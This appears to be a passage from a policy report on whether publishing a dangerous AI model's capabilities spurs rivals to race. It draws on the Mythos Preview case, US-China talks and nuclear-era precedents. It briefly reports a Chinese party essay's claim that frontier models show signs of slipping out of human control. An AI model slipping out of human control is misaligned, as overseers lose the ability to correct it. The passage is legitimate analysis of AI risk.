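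The developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had a stronger claim. Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, reported on 30 June that researchers considered its open-weight model GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, though weaker in general. The British government's AI Security Institute later put GLM-5.2 some months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Both findings could be right, because a model that is good at spotting flaws may still be bad at turning them into attacks. Still, the article's headline went well beyond the evidence.

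Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. His comment shows that a leading Chinese developer used Mythos as a yardstick, but not that Z.ai changed its schedule, since Tang may have been describing progress the company already expected.

### OpenAI's response

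The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. According to *WARNING*, a piece on the sensationalist website Daily AI Bites, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, one week after the Mythos announcement. Nobody plans, trains and tests such a model in a week, or even in the three weeks after the leak, so the timing doesn't prove there is an arms race, as the piece claims it does. At most, the announcement could have led OpenAI to release a model it had already built sooner or to present it differently.

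Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly played down the danger of Mythos Preview, dismissing Anthropic's presentation of it as "fear-based marketing". He had a commercial reason to do so, since OpenAI might lose customers who thought Anthropic had a uniquely powerful model. OpenAI probably learned less from the announcement than any Chinese company did, because GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview.

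A commentary published on 8 June by the Chinese outlet Huxiu quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, accusing Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. It also quotes Tae Kim, a former Wall Street analyst, who linked the company's warnings to its plan to sell shares. The commentary's writer accepts that Mythos is extraordinarily strong and that someone could turn it into a weapon, but he considers Anthropic's account of the danger closer to clever public relations. He sees the company's June proposal for an internationally verified slowdown as an attempt to get ahead of competitors.

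The commentary's writer believed the news about Anthropic's progress but distrusted the warning that came with it. For a developer hoping to encourage restraint, this is close to the worst reading, because in Ding's model such a rival is quicker to speed up. One commentary can't show how Chinese developers saw the matter, but it does show that a reader can believe what a safety publication reveals about progress while rejecting its warning.

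### Disclosure, exclusion or existing plans

The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, describes what Chinese officials were saying in private before President Xi Jinping's September visit to the United States. They feared that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use. They were drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, such as sanctions or a blacklist of American AI companies. These trade measures wouldn't improve Chinese models, and they would hardly hurt Anthropic because it doesn't operate in China.

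By then at least four things could have been driving Chinese behaviour: the disclosure, exclusion from Glasswing on top of Anthropic's older policy of not offering Claude in China, the US government's decision in June to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, and China's years-long effort to reduce its dependence on American technology. Huxiu mentions, for example, that the state's chip investment fund was about to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, the fund's first investment in a company that only makes AI models. Huxiu presents this as a defence of China's AI sovereignty, but negotiations over the investment may well have begun before April.

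The early commentaries and the security veteran's essay appeared in April and May, so the June restrictions can't have caused them. But most of them already contain complaints about exclusion, and their dates can't show how much of the reaction was to the exclusion and how much was to the disclosure.

Comparing companies with different access to the model would better separate the effects of disclosure and exclusion. Google competes with Anthropic but was a Glasswing partner, so it was not excluded. If Google brought forward its own work as much as the excluded companies did, disclosure would be a better explanation than exclusion. British banks wanted to use the model, and by Huxiu's account Anthropic was willing to let them, but they had to wait for American approval. Their exclusion also caused frustration in Britain, a close American ally, where the governor of the Bank of England could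 not explain why some countries got the model sooner than others.

Singapore offers an example of a reader that simply took the warning. Its Cyber Security Agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure to ask boards and senior managers to reassess their defences against AI-driven attacks, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

The best evidence of pursuit would be a rival company's internal plans from before and after April, with a record of why they changed. Testimony from whoever made the decision would be nearly as good. Speeches by people selling security products are much weaker evidence, because these speakers would have mentioned Mythos whatever their companies were doing. None of the public Chinese reactions comes close to this standard.

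Even sincere alarm can be hard to interpret. On the list where Clark posted the essay, another member argued that a government frightened by a rival's weapon would keep quiet about it. Clark replied that China couldn't get thousands of researchers to work on its own Mythos unless they were frightened too. If he is right, published alarm is partly a way to recruit people and raise money, and the amount of it is weak evidence of what the authorities believe.

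### Restricting China's own models

A rival can also copy the way a developer releases a dangerous model. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its staff then predicted what would happen when a Chinese developer built a model as capable as Mythos. One put the chance of a Chinese version of Glasswing, in which ministries and trusted companies would get the model first, at 65%. Another thought an ordinary public release just as likely, and a third expected the state to keep the model secret.

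Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 openly in July without any obvious official scrutiny. But it weakened the hacking skills of the later Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing that model's weights. Anthropic had argued for this kind of precaution, although nobody has shown that Anthropic's example was the reason.

Outsiders could also mistake a withheld model for a sign of restraint. In ChinaTalk's secret-model scenario, state hackers get the model but the public never does, and China's offensive abilities grow quickly.

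### Official talks between the United States and China

Before 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author takes part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, says it went poorly. The Americans talked mostly about misuse of AI, and the Chinese talked about American restrictions on their industry.

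On 24 April 2026, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing. After they met in mid-May, Trump said that they had discussed "standard guardrails", but The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* notes that they signed nothing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. At first, only China seemed enthusiastic. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observed that China had announced the dialogue but the United States had issued no similar statement.

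Geopolitechs argues that Mythos may have been the shock that brought AI safety back onto the agenda, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. Its second explanation is that American officials had come to believe China was only months behind. If China was about to have a similar model, American safety reviews would slow only American companies, and criminals could get from China what they couldn't get from the United States, so Washington would want China to adopt controls too.

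The two explanations are compatible, since Mythos made the danger vivid and the narrow gap made China's cooperation worth having. But neither establishes that publication mattered, because Anthropic could have briefed the US government privately and Washington might have sought talks anyway. Publication probably made more difference in China, where it gave officials and experts a detailed account of the danger the Americans wanted to discuss.

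Disclosure didn't make rivals trust the Americans. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. Some experts feared, with some reason, that joint tests of AI models would become a way to spy on Chinese companies. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported in July that former American officials favoured the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

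The talks still went ahead, and on 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Xi's visit to Washington had led the governments to agree to set up an AI dialogue, hold its next round in November, and create a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

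Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November, before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. The two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and the channel would let each warn the other of serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 17 November, a day before the summit was due to open, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not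 specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

This is progress in communication, but neither country gave up any capability work, and their rivalry continued. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that had stolen American intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply.

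Official Chinese warnings about AI became stronger. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway AI progress might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, considered this the strongest statement about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. A party essay can help prepare for new policy, but it isn't policy itself. By November, Chinese officials had also seen seven more months of evidence from many developers, so the stronger language can't be attributed to Mythos alone.

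### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

OpenAI announced a language model and held it back before Anthropic did. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

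Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made his own version of GPT-2 and would publish it, but decided against it after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington copied OpenAI's caution by releasing its own text generator in stages.

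Gokaslan and Cohen named GPT-2 as their target, so there is little doubt that they were responding to it. The GPT-2 paper made copies possible, but people needed to make them only because OpenAI withheld the full model in February. Chinese companies had a similar reason to build a substitute for Mythos.

Rivals trying to copy Anthropic's Mythos Preview had much less to work from than the people who copied GPT-2. OpenAI had explained GPT-2's design and how it collected the training text, and two graduates could afford to repeat the work. Anthropic published almost nothing about how it built Mythos Preview, and a comparable model costs vastly more. The GPT-2 case is therefore a better guide to whether people will try to copy a withheld model than to how soon they will succeed.

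### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

The clearest case of one developer reacting to news of another's progress involved a rumour about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward, was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems with the help of AI. Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they made a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. OpenAI reports in its own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems.

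OpenAI ran groups of AI agents on different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier question, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. That group found a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The first agents must therefore have started by the morning of 2 September, within about a day of the rumour.

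OpenAI says the rumours and the sudden improvement in its new model both inspired the effort. It might soon have tried the model on famous problems anyway. But the company gave a date, named the trigger and described how it reassigned its computing power, which is much better evidence of cause than anything available about Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reports the 1 September start. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after hearing about his work. The dispute is over whether OpenAI used the work itself. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that it had not, although he said its solution to the full problem followed a similar method. OpenAI also said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

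OpenAI probably reacted faster here than a rival would to a safety publication, because it already had a model that could do the work and only had to redirect computing power, and because a famous prize problem is an unusually clear target. Moving quickly also seems to have done little to weaken safety, since OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. A company that had to train a new model to catch up would need months and might be more tempted to skip tests.

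The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes was also wrong. They had solved a version of the easier problem, which OpenAI learned only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. An exaggerated story about a competitor had been enough for OpenAI to set thousands of agents working. If the two mathematicians had been able to publish a precise account of their result in August, OpenAI would have had less reason to believe that Navier–Stokes had been solved, but it would also have known more about how to approach the problem.

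## Disclosure and secrecy in nuclear and missile races

Few reactions by AI developers are as well documented as OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumour. Historians know much more about the nuclear and missile races of the last century, because archives have opened and many participants have told their stories. These records show how governments interpreted a rival's publications, silences and boasts, and what they did next. The comparison with AI is limited, because the rivals were governments, often at war or close to it, the dangerous weapon was the whole aim of their work, and hardly anything they disclosed was a warning about safety.

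### A French paper on neutrons

In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might produce power or an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results on this question only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he nearly succeeded.

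By early April, several American groups had agreed to hold back papers, and prominent British physicists supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. As far as they knew, the pact came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia University, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first, and a mistaken American press release had led them to think that the important result was already public.

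On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists that such a reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. Both countries then began official research programmes, and Weart thinks the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

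This is better evidence of pursuit than anything in the public reaction to Mythos, because Weart identifies the readers and the letters they wrote. Still, the paper may only have sped up the programmes. German chemists had discovered fission, and Joliot's team assumed that German and Soviet scientists already understood why chain reactions mattered.

### The silence that Flerov noticed

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but those in neutral countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, kept publishing into 1940. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee, without government involvement, controlled what American researchers published on fission.

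Some of the papers they withheld would have been very useful to Germany. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. German scientists measured this absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb.

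The secrecy protected these methods, but an expert could notice that the papers had stopped. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. While serving in the air force, he noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign journals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. The Linda Hall Library says he found no such articles from Britain, the United States or Germany over a two-year period. The American gap was slightly shorter, since the *Physical Review* printed an important paper in June 1940. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart nuclear research.

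Flerov's own discovery got no response from American physicists. A post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Flerov was right about the bomb, but the silence was weaker evidence than it seemed, because cautious physicists with no weapons programme would have left the same gap in the journals. When the American papers stopped in 1940, the United States had only a nearly inactive government committee on uranium. The Manhattan Project did not formally begin until the late summer of 1942, as a historian explains in another interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

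It is also hard to show that his letter changed anything. The museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Boris Dyakov's 2013 history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked confirms that one of Flerov's letters reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science in the wartime government. Kaftanov was an unusually good recipient because he had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered. The government made its first decisions on the subject in May 1942, which fits the timing of Flerov's letters.

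But Soviet leaders had spies, who were a better source than a gap in the journals. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a spy's copy of a secret British report that a bomb was feasible and might take two to three years reached Moscow in October 1941. The Soviet government did not act on it at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick.

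Soviet leaders assumed before such reports arrived that nobody could build a fission weapon in the foreseeable future, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also come in. An archivist's summary of a 1944 letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, credits both the scientists' prodding and the intelligence reports. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in *The New York Review of Books* expresses doubt that Flerov's letter alone would have been enough.

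Flerov's case suggests that a rival can learn from what a developer stops publishing, though it may not learn much. He could tell that others probably took the bomb seriously, but not how far they had got or what method they were using. Even with the stolen British report, which contained more of this information, the Soviet Union started with only a very small effort.

### Guessing at Germany's bomb

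Germany's secrecy had a greater effect on its enemies. The German army put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge of a nuclear project in September 1939, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts. The Allies knew that Germany had first-rate physicists and had discovered fission, but they didn't know what those physicists were achieving. Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger earlier that summer, and fear of a German bomb became one of the main reasons the Americans hurried to build their own.

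Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues use this remark to show how uncertainty about a rival can drive a race. They describe it as something he wrote to Roosevelt, but they cite *Newsweek* from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died. The remark is a judgement in hindsight by someone who helped to start the American effort but did not run it.

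Fear of Germany has also been linked to safety in the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. His colleagues did the calculations and found the danger improbable, though some remained worried until after the first test. The project clearly accepted a risk under pressure, but it is less clear that it skipped a check it would otherwise have made.

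The United States sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to investigate Germany's atomic project, which turned out not to have got very far. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on it in total. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists were not serious. British officers later secretly recorded captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb, and he was unclear about how much uranium one would need.

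This discovery didn't slow the Americans down, as it should have if fear of Germany had been their only reason for haste. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, according to Daniel Ellsberg, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then the United States had a nearly finished weapon and was still at war with Japan.

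News that the German bomb project was going badly might have mattered more if it had come earlier, when the Americans had spent less, but it is hard to see how Germany could have supplied it credibly. Nobody in Washington would have trusted such a statement from Germany during the war. The Allies needed their own people to inspect the laboratories and question the scientists.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

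Soviet spies had described the American bomb in detail before the United States used it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Moscow a full account of the plutonium design. Yet in May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that neither Stalin nor Beria understood how important the bomb would soon be in international relations, even though Fuchs had told them that the Americans planned to test it and use it on Japan.

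The Soviet Union had started a laboratory project once it knew that an atomic bomb was possible, but it began an industrial programme after seeing the bomb's effect on Hiroshima and on the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the high-priority programme to this decision. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, mostly in mining, prospecting and construction.

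In between, on 12 August, the American government published its own history of the project. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) describes it as an administrative history that also covered the basic science. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it, explained which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how. The scientists involved wanted citizens to have the facts they needed to debate atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted it to mark the limit of what anyone could say. He withheld technical details but thought people would easily learn the general picture from newspapers anyway.

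Critics at the time took the opposite view. They thought a country that knew which routes led to a bomb would work out the details once it started. The current argument over system cards is similar, although the Smyth Report revealed far more about methods than the Mythos Preview card did.

The Soviet Union translated the report quickly and published it widely enough for the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to read it in a labour camp. Soviet technical readers studied it closely. The first American edition mentioned that an unexpected by-product had nearly stopped the large reactors at Hanford from working, but a later edition omitted the sentence. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found that the Russian translation followed the later edition but included the missing sentence word for word. A careful reader had probably inferred from the removal that the sentence mattered.

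Historians have not been able to measure how much the report helped. According to the New York Review of Books, the report and secret information both helped Soviet scientists choose among the possible methods, and the scientists also benefited from knowing a bomb would work. They already had much of this information. Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says that by mid-1943 spies had supplied 237 documents on producing plutonium and enriched uranium. The Soviet Union also tried every main method at once, so it had less need for advice on which to choose.

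The report may have been more useful to people who could not see the stolen documents, because it was published as a book that all of Kurchatov's scientists could read. Kurchatov had to be careful about whom he showed the documents to, and many of his scientists believed that his information came from another Soviet team.

Estimates of how much espionage helped the Soviet Union give a rough upper limit on the time the Smyth Report saved it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a judgement that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. The spies supplied far more detail than Smyth did, including a design that the Soviets copied, so his report probably saved less time than that. The Soviet Union was also badly short of uranium in August 1945, and even a perfect description of the bomb would not have changed that. Holloway recounts that finding about 100 tons of uranium oxide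 in Germany saved Kurchatov's team a year in building its first reactor.

Kruglov takes publication as a sign that the Americans expected the Soviet Union to need at least ten years, which would have made publishing seem low-risk. But the passage he quotes mentions the help that Soviet scientists got from intelligence, which an official American report would hardly have discussed in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Americans thought this was remarkably fast, although it was about two years behind Kurchatov's original schedule.

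The government could also have told Stalin about the bomb in advance. An official American committee had recommended this, and the physicist Niels Bohr hoped that openness would lead to international control. Holloway once largely agreed with Bohr but now thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and might have taken the news as a threat. Telling Stalin what he already knew might still have slightly reduced the mistrust that followed.

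### The hydrogen bomb

The next stage of the race shows that a country can learn that a rival is ahead without learning how it got there. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) draws on a detailed account by German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist who used records from a closed presidential archive. President Truman's decision in January 1950 to develop a hydrogen bomb made the Soviet effort more urgent, as did the American tests of 1952 and 1954. Soviet designers sped up because of what the Americans had achieved, but they learned nothing of interest from the 1952 test about how to build the weapon.

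Stolen methods could mislead the Soviets. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which first interested the Soviets in the subject, but the main design did not work. Soviet scientists kept trying to make their version of it work until early 1954, although they also developed a different design of their own and tested it in August 1953.

Disclosure hurried the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, but secrecy also hurried the American one. Before that test, the United States had no information about the Soviet programme. In 1950, supporters of an American hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union had built its atomic bomb sooner than expected and might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb.

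Rivals can also detect a weapons test without the tester's cooperation. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test, but the US Naval Research Laboratory detected it from a long distance, and Truman announced it three weeks later. A rival that reads about an unreleased AI model, however, has to rely on the developer's description or on assessors the developer has given access. The hydrogen bomb is therefore better evidence of how states respond to proof of a lead than to a published claim.

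### Missile boasts and Sputnik

In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union published false claims about its capabilities. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped that the United States would think it was too far behind to compete in intercontinental missiles and would give way in foreign policy. The firms in Kocourek's patent race similarly reveal a breakthrough to discourage a competitor, but they can only reveal breakthroughs they have actually made.

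American officials believed at least part of the story. By 1957 the US Air Force privately thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and built up its force quickly. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race. But by their figures, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. It built or deployed over nine-tenths of them after learning that it was ahead. Some were probably on order by 1961, and the mistaken estimates may have led to plans and factories that were hard to stop. Even so, accurate information did not end the build-up. The case is good evidence that exaggerating a lead can provoke a rival,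 but it gives little reason to expect that correcting the exaggeration will calm the rival.

In the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Americans had known about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American programme only after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

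The speed of this response shows how close the Americans were. They already had a satellite programme, just as OpenAI already had a model that could work on Navier–Stokes. The response continued long after they had caught up, and from 1964 to 1966 the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on NASA.

### A table of historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate their model of technology races. They sort the cases by whether states knew each other's capabilities and by the size of the gap between a capable leader and its follower. For each combination, they give how much risk they expect the follower to take.

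| What rivals know | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the missile race |
| Both capabilities | High: the space race | Low: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Sputnik fits its cell fairly well because the gap was small, the launch made it public, and the United States sped up. The other three cases are harder to place.

The United States led the missile race but behaved like a worried follower. Partly because of public boasts, it held a definite, false belief about its rival rather than simply being uncertain. If beliefs are what matter, the Americans should have given up, as the Soviet Union hoped, because they thought they faced a large gap. The missile race and the space race also began in the same month between the same two countries, and both depended on long-range rockets. American officials considered the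 two together because a satellite launch was strong evidence of Soviet rocketry. An analyst could reasonably have put them in the same row.

South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race, because rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But South Africa was decades behind the two superpowers, which had no reason to race against six bombs. If the relevant rivals were its neighbours, the paper would need to show that they could have joined a nuclear race and would have if they had known. The secrecy was also only partial, since the United States suspected the programme enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

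Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have given up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states such as Argentina and Brazil hold back because everyone can see how far they are behind the nuclear powers. But either the technology they receive or the risk of international retaliation for breaking the treaty could explain their restraint on its own. North Korea did build weapons, which the paper attributes to high enmity. That may be correct, but no independent measure of enmity supports it, so almost any exception to the theory could be explained the same way.

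The paper presents these cases as illustrations and gives no rule for choosing them. One case per cell would be too few to test the model even if all four fitted. None of the four accounts describes a state skipping a safety check to get ahead, which is the source of risk in the model. The paper mentions the Challenger disaster as a sign of the dangers of a space race, but the shuttle exploded in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. Teller's worry about the atmosphere, which isn't in the table, is a much better example of the trade-off between speed and safety.

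The paper's explanation of nuclear secrecy, which suggests that scientists became less open as the race became more decisive, is also doubtful. Szilard was already asking for secrecy when most physicists thought a bomb unlikely. The Americans could forecast fairly well by 1942 when they would have a bomb, but they had imposed secrecy in mid-1940, when estimates of the uranium needed still varied enormously. Estimates made in 1939 and 1940 ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now felt they were "essentially on a war basis". He was reacting to the German advance through France, which in the model's terms is closer to a rise in enmity.

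The Soviet atomic bomb fits the table least well. After Hiroshima both sides knew that the United States had a working weapon, while the Soviet project had perhaps 1,000 people in a devastated country. Stalin made the bomb his first priority even though such a large and public gap should have discouraged the Soviet Union. High enmity partly explains this, and so does the value of finishing second. The model assumes that only one state wins, but the second country to build an atomic bomb still has one. A follower therefore has good reason to keep going however far behind it is, as does an AI company that can expect to earn billions from the second-best model.
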